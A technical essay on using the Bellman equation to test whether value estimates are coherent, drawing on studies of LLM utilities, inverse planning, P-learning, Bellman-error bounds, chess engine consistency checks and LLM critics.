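Each process has four utilities and two free rewards, which leaves two conditions per process and 40 in total. If the fit also chose a discount factor for each process, one condition per process would remain. If the starting states could have their own rewards, no conditions would remain and every model would fit perfectly. The models did not fit perfectly, so the test was at least somewhat informative.

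The misfit fell as models became more capable. Its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.56. As a control, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making promotion less likely. They report that the misfit was then much higher, and its correlation with capability was only 0.13. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and included GPT-4o.

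The control shows that the utilities fit realistic dynamics better than unrealistic ones, so not every set of numbers would pass the test. But the control does not show that the models arrived at their utilities by considering consequences. A model might rate hard work highly because people usually write about it with approval, and such ratings would also fit the realistic probabilities better. One could separate these explanations by giving the model different probabilities in the prompt and checking whether its utilities for the starting states change to match.

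A model could also fail the test for the same reason as the other Bob. If it disliked hard work for its own sake, its utility for that state would be lower than the terminal rewards imply, and the mismatch would count against it. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that utilities can represent absolute moral constraints only awkwardly, by using infinite values.

### The discount factor as a restriction

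Using one discount factor throughout is also a restriction, and it can matter even when the rewards are unrestricted. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) imagines an agent that walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The paper also assigns reasonable-looking utilities to several routes that include jumps, but no three-state MDP with a fixed discount factor can represent these utilities.

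The difficulty comes from comparing the same jump at different times. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, so each step there must pay 50(1 − γ). If jumping now is worth U₀, then jumping one step later must be worth

U₁ = 50(1 − γ) + γU₀, and so 50 − U₁ = γ(50 − U₀)

Each further delay must multiply the utility's distance from 50 by γ. With γ = 0.9 and U₀ = 10, the next two utilities must be 14 and 17.6. No reward would fit an agent that valued the three routes at 10, 14 and 20, even though each value is plausible on its own. We could not detect this inconsistency from state values alone, because they give only the value of the best route from each state.

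*Utility Engineering* includes an experiment relevant to this restriction, in which models chose between $1,000 now and various amounts 1 to 60 months later. With a fixed discount factor, each extra month reduces a payment's value by the same proportion. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices much better, and the hyperbolic fit improved with capability across models. Under a hyperbola such as 1/(1 + 0.1n), where n is the delay in months, the first month removes about 9% of the remaining value and the eleventh only about 5%. Values that follow this curve fail the end-reward test for every fixed γ.

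Letting the discount factor differ between states makes the test easier to pass. In the A-B-T example with reward only for finishing, if each state can have its own discount factor between 0 and 1, the half-line widens into a wedge that contains every pair with 0 < V(A) < V(B). Scores of 5 for A and 2 for B still fail, but an evaluator that scores A at 1 and B at 10 now passes, with a discount factor of 0.1 at A.

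## What if the agent's beliefs or way of planning are unknown too?

The Bellman equation relates an agent's values to the reward, the dynamics, the discount factor and the rule by which the agent chooses actions. If the two sides of the equation differ, changing any one of these may make them equal. Suppose an evaluator in the A-B-T example scores A at 5 and B at 10. Under the real reward, with γ = 0.9, the score for B is right, but the backup at A is 9, so the Bellman error there is 4. Each row of the table shows one change that removes the error.

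| Change | Q(A, stay) | Q(A, go) | V(A) if finishing paid 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent believes "go" succeeds one time in nine and otherwise leaves it at A | 4.5 | 5 | 10 |
| The agent discounts at 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Going costs the agent 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 14 |
| The agent goes one time in nine and otherwise stays | 4.5 | 9 | 10 |

In the first row, for example, going is worth 0.9 × (1/9 × 10 + 8/9 × 5) = 5. The last row uses the policy equation instead of the optimality equation, because this agent doesn't always take its best action.

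The first and third rows have the same Q-values, so we can't tell from even a full table of action scores whether the agent doubts that going will work or dislikes going. Doubling the reward for finishing would distinguish the two explanations. The doubtful agent's score for A would double to 10, while the other agent's would rise to 14, because its dislike of going would still subtract only 4.

Changing the agent's beliefs can make fewer evaluators Bellman-consistent than changing the reward can, because an expected next value must lie between the lowest and highest scores. For example, no belief about the dynamics can make the evaluator that scores A at 5 and B at 2 consistent. Finishing from B gives an immediate reward of 10, so B must be worth at least 10 wherever the agent thinks finishing leads.

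People do act on mistaken beliefs about how things work. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, suggest that seemingly poor actions may be nearly optimal under the person's own model of the dynamics. They estimate that model from behaviour, which gave more accurate inferences about what people intended in simulations and a study with 12 participants. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) infers the reward and the agent's assumed dynamics together, and recovered both for a simulated agent. This works because it assumes that the agent plans optimally given its beliefs, and because it considers only tasks described by a chosen set of parameters.

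### Different dynamics with the same values

Even if we know the reward, the discount factor and the choice rule, an agent's values may not determine its beliefs. Suppose the reward of 10 is for arriving at T, by whatever route. An agent that scores A at 5 and B at 10 might believe that "go" reaches B one time in nine. Or it might believe that "go" jumps straight to T one time in eleven and otherwise leaves it at A:

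1/11 × 10 + 10/11 × 0.9 × 5 = 5

The two beliefs give the same values for both states and all four actions.

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models of an environment value equivalent if they give the same Bellman backups for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions. A program that uses its model only to compute values can therefore learn a simpler model that omits any detail that doesn't affect them. Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle explains the success of several programs, including MuZero, which plays Go, chess and Atari games.

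Adding policies or value functions to the chosen sets rules out more models. With a known reward, n states and k actions, the transition probabilities that remain possible form a set of dimension at most

n(nk − mj)

where m is the number of independent policies and j the number of independent value functions. When m = k and j = n, only the true dynamics remain. An agent trained on a single task has only one optimal value function, but an agent trained on many tasks has one for each.

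### Working out the dynamics from Q-values

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, ask when such an agent's Q-values determine the dynamics. They assume that the observer knows the agent's policy, its discount factor and the reward for each of its goals, and that rewards depend on the state in which the agent arrives. For a goal g, arriving in state s′ is worth

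M(s′,g) = r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g)

Each Q-value is the average of these amounts over the possible next states. If M is a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each state, and P(s,a) lists the probabilities of the next states, the Bellman equation becomes

M P(s,a) = Q(s,a)

This is a set of linear equations in which only the probabilities are unknown.

In a deterministic environment each action leads to one state, so its Q-values must match one column of M. In the A-B-T example, with a reward of 10 for arriving at T, arriving at A is worth 8.1, at B 9 and at T 10. The optimal Q-values are 8.1 for staying and for going back, 9 for going and 10 for finishing. Matching these values shows that staying and going back lead to A, going leads to B and finishing leads to T.

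One goal is enough here because the three columns differ. Letcher and colleagues prove that this holds for almost every reward function, meaning that a reward drawn at random from a continuous distribution fails with probability zero. The exceptions include some natural rewards. For example, in a maze with one goal cell, two cells at the same distance from it have the same value, so we can't tell which of them an action leads to. Adding a little random noise to the rewards solves this.

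The Q-values don't have to be exact either. If the closest two columns are Δ apart, matching finds the right states as long as every error is below Δ/(2(1 + γk)). In the example Δ is 0.9, so matching still works with errors of up to about 0.16.

Random transitions require more goals. Consider the agent that believes "go" succeeds one time in nine, and write p for its believed probabilities of arriving in each state. Its score of 5 for going gives

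4.5p(A) + 9p(B) + 10p(T) = 5

Many probabilities satisfy this, including the jump to T. Now give the agent a second goal, which pays 1 for each arrival at A. Staying there forever is worth 10, and so is going back from B. The agent scores going at about 9.89, which gives

10p(A) + 9p(B) = 9.89

Since the probabilities also sum to 1, the only solution is 8/9 for A, 1/9 for B and 0 for T.

In general, having as many goals as states is enough to determine the dynamics for almost every choice of rewards. For example, there can be one goal for each state that gives reward only for arriving there, which works for all but a finite number of discount factors. If only N states can follow an action, N − 1 goals are usually enough when the observer already knows which states those are, and 2N − 1 when the observer doesn't. With a single goal, even the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor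 can leave the dynamics undetermined. Letcher and colleagues found environments where this happens for any number of states from four upwards.

They call their method for finding the probabilities P-learning, by analogy with Q-learning. Q-learning adjusts values to fit the environment, while P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment to reduce the Bellman error. With a table of probabilities and a small enough step size, it converges to

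P = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

where P₀ is the initial guess and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that may not have one. The second term keeps whatever part of the initial guess the Q-values can't correct. If the columns of M are linearly independent, that term is zero and the answer doesn't depend on the guess.

With too few goals, P-learning may not produce a valid probability distribution. With only the first goal in the example and an initial guess of one third for each state, it arrives at about 0.27, 0.21 and 0.19, which sum to 0.67. A variant restores valid probabilities after every step.

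The Bellman equation is a real constraint here because the rewards are given, whereas any Q-function can satisfy it when the reward is free. For each state and action, there are n − 1 free probabilities and one equation per goal. With n or more goals, an arbitrary table of Q-values would usually fit no dynamics at all. If we could also choose a reward for each state and action, every possible dynamics would fit, because we could solve for the reward that makes each goal's Q-function consistent with it.

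### How well the method works

Letcher and colleagues tested the method on FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. They extracted a model from each agent's Q-values and used it to plan for two goals the agent had never seen.

| Version | What happens after an action | Training goals | Result on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The agent moves as intended | 1 | Optimal |
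| Windy | Half the time the agent moves sideways instead | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The deterministic version used rewards with added noise. In the windy version, the researchers limited the possible next states to the current cell and its four neighbours. The teleporting version did better than the theory guarantees, since the general theorem requires 68 goals.

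They also trained agents on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, using only four goals, all fingertip positions. The Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012. The model can be accurate because the method depends on whether the values of successive states are consistent with each other, and they can be consistent even when all of them are wrong. Planning with the model gave nearly optimal results on new goals, including one that required the joints to reach a certain speed.

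Across 42 network sizes, agents that performed better on their training goals also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A more suitable network could improve both, so the correlation doesn't show that accurate models made the agents perform better.

On the mountain car problem, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on positions and another on velocities. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Agents with different objectives can evidently contain much the same model, though some of the shared error may come from the extraction method. They have not tested P-learning in very large finite environments, and their results don't cover agents that see only part of the state.

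### When the way of planning is unknown

P-learning requires the agent's values and rewards, and an observer of human behaviour has neither. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider an observer who knows the dynamics and a person's complete policy but not how the person plans. They describe the person by a reward R and a planner p, which is any function that turns rewards into policies. The observer must find a pair (p, R) such that p(R) equals the observed policy.

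Any reward will do, because some planner ignores its input and always returns that policy. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the others
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

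If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, so does the opposite planner with the negated reward. An agent that goes from A to B and finishes could be maximising a reward of 10 for finishing or minimising a reward of −10 for finishing. An assistant that accepted the second explanation would try to stop the agent from finishing.

With a known planner, observing an agent in several environments can remove much of the ambiguity about its reward. This doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because the two opposite pairs predict the same behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result to show how large a loss the ambiguity can cause. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

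Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to rule out the three constructed pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour lets us compute the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three constructed pairs, so they are never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer a reward to its opposite.

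They also argue that a pair people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the constructed ones. It would have to specify every bias in detail, such as how much the last digits of someone's social security number affect what they will pay for chocolate or wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and they state its conclusion as a conjecture.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is to accept the constructions but reject the conjecture. Human behaviour is complex, and the shortest program that produces it might work by combining a person's real motives with their real biases. The constructed pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable pair, because each would have to contain that pair to compute the policy. The reply also includes an analogy to physics, where one could similarly replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, but few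 people conclude from this that simplicity is useless there.

This reply weakens the conjecture without answering the problem of opposite rewards.

An observer can also use what people say about their wants and the habits they regret, but only by assuming something about their honesty and self-knowledge, because a statement is a kind of behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about each other's motives. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a plausible reward or a reasonable way to plan, and that an inference program needs such assumptions too.

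In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well an observer can infer a person's rewards and way of planning under a few assumptions. They first assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't distinguish someone who tries to maximize a reward from someone who tries to minimize its negative, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person plans almost optimally.

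They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on 14 × 14 grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, with and without random mistakes. They used a neural network to learn the planner, then inferred the rewards. The table shows how much of the available reward an optimal planner would collect using the inferred rewards, averaged over the demonstrators.

| Method | Share of available reward |
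|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last method's rewards were almost useless, but it predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from a near-optimal planner. A program can therefore predict behaviour well without having correctly separated the reward from the planner.

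Learning the planner also loses some reward, because the network plans only approximately. For optimal demonstrators, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1% of the available reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. However, the exact calculation recovered only about 9% for two of the demonstrators that made random mistakes.

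### Learning a model and values together

Some reinforcement learning programs learn a model of the environment, including its rewards, alongside their values. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) calls the model and values self-consistent if the values satisfy the policy version of the Bellman equation under the learned model. The true model and values are self-consistent, so training a program towards self-consistency might speed up learning.

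But a program can also become self-consistent by changing its model to suit its values. Suppose it has learned that finishing from B gives a reward of 10, but it values B at 2. The Bellman error for a policy that finishes is 8. If training reduces the squared error by adjusting both numbers at the same rate, both become 6, and the error is zero even though both numbers are wrong. A model that predicts no reward anywhere is also consistent with values of zero everywhere. Farquhar and colleagues write that "self-consistency is *not* all you need" and combine it with ordinary training on real experience, which would move the predicted reward for finishing back towards 10.

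They compared three ways of reducing the error along paths that the program simulates with its model. The residual update adjusts both sides of the equation. The direct update treats the reward plus the discounted next value as a fixed target and adjusts the prediction for the current state. Since the model generated that state, the update can change the learned dynamics as well as the values, but it never changes the learned reward. The reverse update holds the current value fixed and adjusts the reward and the discounted next value. For comparison, they also tested Dyna, an older method that changes only the values to fit the model.

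In small random MDPs, the direct update learned the values of a fixed policy faster than Dyna. The residual update didn't help, and the reverse update made learning worse. These differences were smaller when the program also had to improve its policy. With neural networks, on five Atari games and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the direct update improved learning in all but one environment. The reverse update helped in several, but Dyna consistently made performance worse. The residual update also performed badly, and the researchers suspect it pushed the model towards trivial solutions.

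In wider tests, the direct update modestly improved the median score across 57 Atari games and beat the baseline at Go on a 9 × 9 board. Part of the benefit came from imagining new sequences of actions, since replaying the actions the agent had taken worked considerably less well.

Self-consistency can also spread errors. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the initial reward model, the direct update lost its effectiveness faster than Dyna did. A wrong reward distorts only the values in Dyna, but with the direct update it can also distort the learned dynamics, which then distort the values further until real experience corrects the reward.

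## Once the reward is fixed, what does a small Bellman error show?

With a known reward, known dynamics and a discount factor below 1, a Bellman error of zero in every state means the values are exactly right. Few real evaluators reach zero, so we need to know how wrong the values can be when the error is small.

Let ε be the size of the largest Bellman error in any state, and let D be the largest distance between the evaluator's values V̂ and the correct values V*. Each value is within ε of its own backup. That backup is within γD of V*, because V* equals its own backup and the backup is a contraction. Therefore

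D ≤ ε + γD, and so D ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

Similar reasoning gives a lower limit, and together the two are

ε/(1 + γ) ≤ D ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

In the A-B-T example, where γ is 0.9, the evaluator that scores A at 5 and B at 2 has a largest Bellman error of 8. Its largest value error must lie between 4.2 and 80, and is in fact 8.

A given Bellman error allows a wider range of value errors as γ approaches 1. Suppose γ is 0.99, the process never ends and every value is 10 too high. The backups are then 9.9 too high, so the Bellman error is only 0.1 in size.

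The optimality equation can hide such an excess even when there are terminal states, whose value must be zero and so ought to expose it. In the A-B-T example with γ = 0.99, the correct values are 9.9 for A and 10 for B. If an evaluator scores them at 19.9 and 20, the error at A is 0.99 × 20 − 19.9 = −0.1. At B, finishing is worth 10 but going back appears to be worth 0.99 × 19.9 ≈ 19.7, so the error is only −0.3. An agent that follows these scores goes back and forth forever and collects no reward.

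The bound on D also limits how much such an agent can lose. A greedy agent takes the actions that attain the maximum in the backup, so V̂ has the same Bellman errors under the greedy policy's Bellman equation. V̂ is therefore within ε/(1 − γ) of both V* and that policy's values, so the policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). In the last example this limit is about 60, although no policy can lose more than 10. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) proves a tighter limit, proportional to the square of the Bellman error, but only for values near the optimum and under certain stability conditions.

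Without discounting, 1 − γ is zero and the bound is useless. If the process has a limited number of steps, we can add up the errors instead. *CC-AOS* (2026), which studies when to stop a process that is costly to continue, proves that the value error is at most the sum, over the remaining steps, of the largest Bellman error at each step. If no Bellman error exceeds 0.01, this bound is 0.4 with 40 steps remaining and 10 with 1,000.

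### Errors that cancel

As Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, these wide ranges matter in practice. They consider the values of a fixed policy. If Δ is the evaluator's value minus the correct one, then

Bellman error at (s,a) = γE[Δ(s′,a′)] − Δ(s,a)

An error that neighbouring states share mostly cancels in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, values that are each 1 too high or 1 too low at random have Bellman errors with an average size of about 1. Values that are all 50 too high have Bellman errors of only 0.5, even though they are fifty times as far from the true values.

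We can also calculate the value error from the Bellman errors. It is minus the discounted sum of the Bellman errors at every state the policy visits from the current state on, including states missing from the data. A Bellman error of −0.1 at every step makes the value 10 too high.

Suppose all rewards are zero and the data contain a single step, from s₀ to s₁. A value function that assigns 99 to s₀ and 100 to s₁ has no Bellman error on this step when γ is 0.99, although both values should be zero. Each recorded step supplies one equation, but it can also introduce a new unknown, the value of the next state and action under the policy. Missing data therefore leave the values undetermined, just as an unfixed reward does. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the data lack a state-action pair that the policy would reach, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation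 exactly on the data.

They tested this on five simulated robots with deterministic dynamics, which let them compute each Bellman error exactly. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation to reduce the difference between them. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) treats the backup as a fixed target, moves the values towards it and then updates the target. A third method fits the values directly to observed returns.

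The researchers first trained all three methods on a million steps taken by the policy they wanted to evaluate. BRM generally had the lowest Bellman error and the third method the highest, but BRM's values were usually the least accurate. They then trained BRM and FQE on data from noisier versions of the policy. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error and the average value error as a fraction of the average correct value.

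| Robot | Noise | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | none | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid | none | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

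FQE had a larger Bellman error than BRM but a smaller value error in all 25 combinations of robot and noise level. On the noisiest Humanoid data, FQE's Bellman error was nearly 7,000 times BRM's, but its value error was less than a sixth of BRM's.

The Bellman error correlated strongly with the value error in one setting, among value functions trained by the same method and tested on the policy's own steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that these functions are biased in similar ways, so their errors cancel to a similar degree.

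### States that look the same

Sutton and Barto show in their textbook that the Bellman error may be impossible to learn from any amount of data if the learner can't tell some states apart. They compare two processes in which the learner makes no choices.

In the first process, A leads to B with a reward of 0. From B, the process returns to A with a reward of 1 half the time and stays at B with a reward of −1 otherwise. The second process has two versions of B that look identical, and A leads to each with equal probability. One version always returns to A with a reward of 1. The other always gives a reward of −1 and then leads to either version of B with equal probability.

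In both processes, an observer sees an A followed by a reward of 0, then a run of Bs that each give −1 except the last, which gives 1. The run lengths also have the same distribution. If an evaluator assigns every state a value of zero, its Bellman error is zero throughout the first process. In the second, the error is 1 at one version of B and −1 at the other, so the mean squared error is ⅔. An observer who sees only these letters and rewards can't tell whether the mean squared error is 0 or ⅔, however much data they collect.

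Zero is the most accurate score for both labels in both processes. But in the second process, as γ approaches 1, the scores that minimise the squared Bellman error approach −½ for A and 0 for B. Lowering A's score reduces the error on the step from B to A.

Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026), in *Commit to the Bit*, give a more extreme case, a corridor whose cells all look the same and so must share one score. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for entering, −1 for each of nine moves inside and 10 for leaving. The rewards after entry add up to 1, so the whole trip is worth 0. Each move inside leaves an error of 1 whatever the shared score is, so only the last cell determines which score minimises the squared Bellman error. That score is 10, which makes the trip look worth 9. Eberhard and colleagues propose a "Bellman risk" that depends only on observations and rewards, and prove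 that it can be learned. Any measure that depends only on observations and rewards must give the same result for Sutton and Barto's two processes.

### Defences of the Bellman error

Some later work defends the Bellman error for particular uses. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) used it to choose the best of many policies from logged data alone. Many researchers had abandoned this use of the error after poor results, but the paper identifies conditions under which it should work and gives a more accurate way to estimate the error. The method did well on several tasks, including Atari games.

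Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, defend the Bellman error as a training objective. When a program represents values with a limited set of features, repeated backups may never converge, whereas their method of reducing the Bellman error is guaranteed to. They also prove that their objective lies between two multiples of the squared distance from Q*. But with γ = 0.99, the larger multiple is about 40,000 times the smaller, before multiplying by the square of the number of state-action pairs. Convergence therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy. Lee and Yang also cite work by Geist and others, who found that the Bellman error can be a poor guide to a policy's quality unless the test data come from the states that an optimal policy visits.

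### What a coherence score must specify

Shaping the reward and the values together leaves every Bellman error unchanged. If we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and subtract Φ from the values, the error becomes

maxₐ E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V̂(s′) − Φ(s′))] − (V̂(s) − Φ(s))

and all the terms in Φ cancel. If we shape only one of them, the error usually changes. The table shows this for the evaluator that scores A at 5 and B at 2, using a potential of 3 at B and 0 elsewhere. It also shows the effect of other changes to the test.

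| Test | Error at A | Error at B |
|---|---|---|
| Original task, γ = 0.9 | −0.5 | 8 |
| Reward and scores both shaped | −0.5 | 8 |
| Only the reward shaped | −0.5 | 5 |
| Only the scores shaped | −0.5 | 11 |
| Reward and scores multiplied by 10 | −5 | 80 |
| γ = 0.5 | −2.5 | 8 |
| Finishing fails half the time, leaving the agent at B | −0.5 | 3.9 |
| Policy equation for a coin-tosser | −1.85 | 5.25 |

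The average also depends on which states we test. It is 4.25 in size if A and B count equally. But an agent that starts at A and follows these scores stays there, so the average over the states it visits is only 0.5.

We can compare two evaluators only under the same reward, scale, dynamics, discount factor, backup rule and distribution of states. Converting two rewards to a canonical form can show that they are equivalent, but we must then shift the scores to match.

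A full report for this evaluator could be short: "The mean absolute Bellman error is 4.25 under the optimality equation, with a reward of 10 for finishing and 0 otherwise, γ = 0.9, the true dynamics, and equal weight on A and B. We fixed all of these before seeing the scores. An evaluator that scores everything at zero has an error of 5." Readers need the last figure for comparison because 4.25 means little alone. A report based on logged data should also state whether it averages over possible next states before measuring the size of the error, and which relevant states are missing from the data.

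### Chess engines

The rules of chess fix both the dynamics and the reward, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this to look for mistakes in engines that play better than any human. They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network and looks ahead with a tree search. By default, it searched 400 nodes (positions) per evaluation.

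Two of their checks are Bellman tests. If a player has only one legal move, the position must have the same value before and after it, except that the sign changes because the opponent is now to move. The same should hold when the engine plays the move it recommends. The other two use symmetry. Swapping the two sides' positions should not change the evaluation, and neither should rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling. The researchers took 400,000 positions from master games for most checks and generated 200,000 for the rotations and reflections. The table shows how often Leela's two evaluations differed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 to 1.

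| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but could be serious. In one master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate. A failed check shows that at least one of the two evaluations is wrong, but not which one. Passing is weaker evidence, since an engine that rated every position in these samples a draw would pass all four checks.

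The failure rate depends on the choice of positions. When Fluri and colleagues searched for inconsistent positions with an evolutionary algorithm, the share with differences above 0.75 rose from 0.01% to between 0.08% and 0.2% over three runs. They also tested Stockfish, another leading engine, but warn against comparing its figures directly with Leela's because the two use different scales. Stockfish gives a score of 1 when a win is likely enough, while Leela gives it only for a forced checkmate.

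More search made Leela more consistent on the recommended-move check.

| Nodes searched | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

Search helps because it backs up values from later positions, where the outcome is often clearer. An agent using the evaluator that scores A at 5 and B at 2 stays at A if it looks one step ahead. If it looks two steps ahead, it finds the reward for finishing, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 from A, and goes to B. The agent still uses the same scores but relies on them less.

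Search is much slower to correct an error that all the later positions share. With γ = 0.99 and scores of 19.9 and 20, an agent at B must look 69 steps ahead for finishing to seem better than looping, because discounting takes that many steps to reduce a final score of 20 to less than 10. So the errors that are hardest to see in the Bellman error can also be the hardest to remove by searching.

Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of Stockfish to match Leela's playing strength. The version with a hand-written evaluation had to search about 4.1 million nodes, while the version with a neural network needed 81,000. The hand-written version was more consistent, with recommended-move differences above 0.25 in 1.6% of positions, compared with 5.1% for the neural version. When limited to 81,000 nodes, it was about as inconsistent as the neural version or worse. The researchers call this slight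 evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation.

### Value models for language models

Many language models train on tasks with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the value of a partial solution is then the model's chance of getting the answer right from there. Researchers can estimate this chance by having the model finish the solution many times, so they can measure value errors directly.

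Some researchers measure consistency instead. In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained models to score each step of a solution so that successive scores agree. They measured agreement by the temporal-difference (TD) error, |r + γV(next step) − V(current step)|, which averaged 0.174 for their model and 0.281 for a conventionally trained one.

The TD error uses the next step that occurred, whereas the Bellman error averages over all possible next steps. Correct values can therefore have large TD errors. Suppose the first step of a two-step solution is right half the time and determines whether the answer is correct. The table compares the correct values with two other sets, the first of which comes from an example by Sutton and Barto.

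| Scores | Before the first step | After a right or wrong step | Mean absolute TD error | Mean squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Smoothed | 0.5 | 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The absolute error does not distinguish the three, and the squared error is lower for the smoothed scores. The lower error of Zhang and colleagues' model is therefore evidence that its scores are smooth, not that they are accurate. Better evidence of accuracy is that using its scores improved results by up to 6.6% when choosing the best of many answers and by up to 23.7% in tree search.

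Critics, the value networks that PPO trains alongside a policy, have often done poorly when measured directly. In *VinePPO* (2024), a critic asked to pick the best of five possible next reasoning steps did little better than chance for most of training. *Hista and Numca* (2026) compared critics' predictions with values estimated from large numbers of completions and found that the predictions regularly collapsed to a simple baseline. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports much smaller errors for generative critics than for standard ones at every model size tested.

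A critic's value can also fail to fall at the step where a mistake occurs. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found this in preliminary experiments, even though the mistake later led to a contradiction. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing reasoning steps had a large effect on how reward models scored solutions, but removing the question had little effect. Such a model may reward a solution for being internally consistent, even if it answers a different question.

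An imperfect critic can still improve decisions. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model agent on 274 household tasks from ALFWorld. At each step, the agent proposed four actions. The researchers tried each distinct action in a copy of the environment, and the agent took the one whose resulting state the critic valued most.

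| How the agent chose its action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One proposal, taken as it came | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among the four | 56.9% |
| Majority vote, unless an action completed the task at once | 59.5% |
| Critic's value of the predicted next state | 66.4% |
| Critic's value of the actual next state | 70.4% |

Most of the gain came from judging intermediate states, since recognising immediate success added only 2.6 points to the majority vote. Yet when Gao and colleagues compared 195 pairs of actions, the critic ranked only 57% correctly. They estimated each action's chance of success from three attempts, so some of the apparent mistakes may come from noise in those estimates. The critic correctly ranked 71% of the pairs in the quarter where its two values differed most, and 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action always succeeded and the other always failed.

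The predicted states came from a second model that had learned how the environment responds to actions. Its predictions were exact for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. When the researchers removed newly revealed objects from the real observations, success fell from 70.4% to 59.1%.
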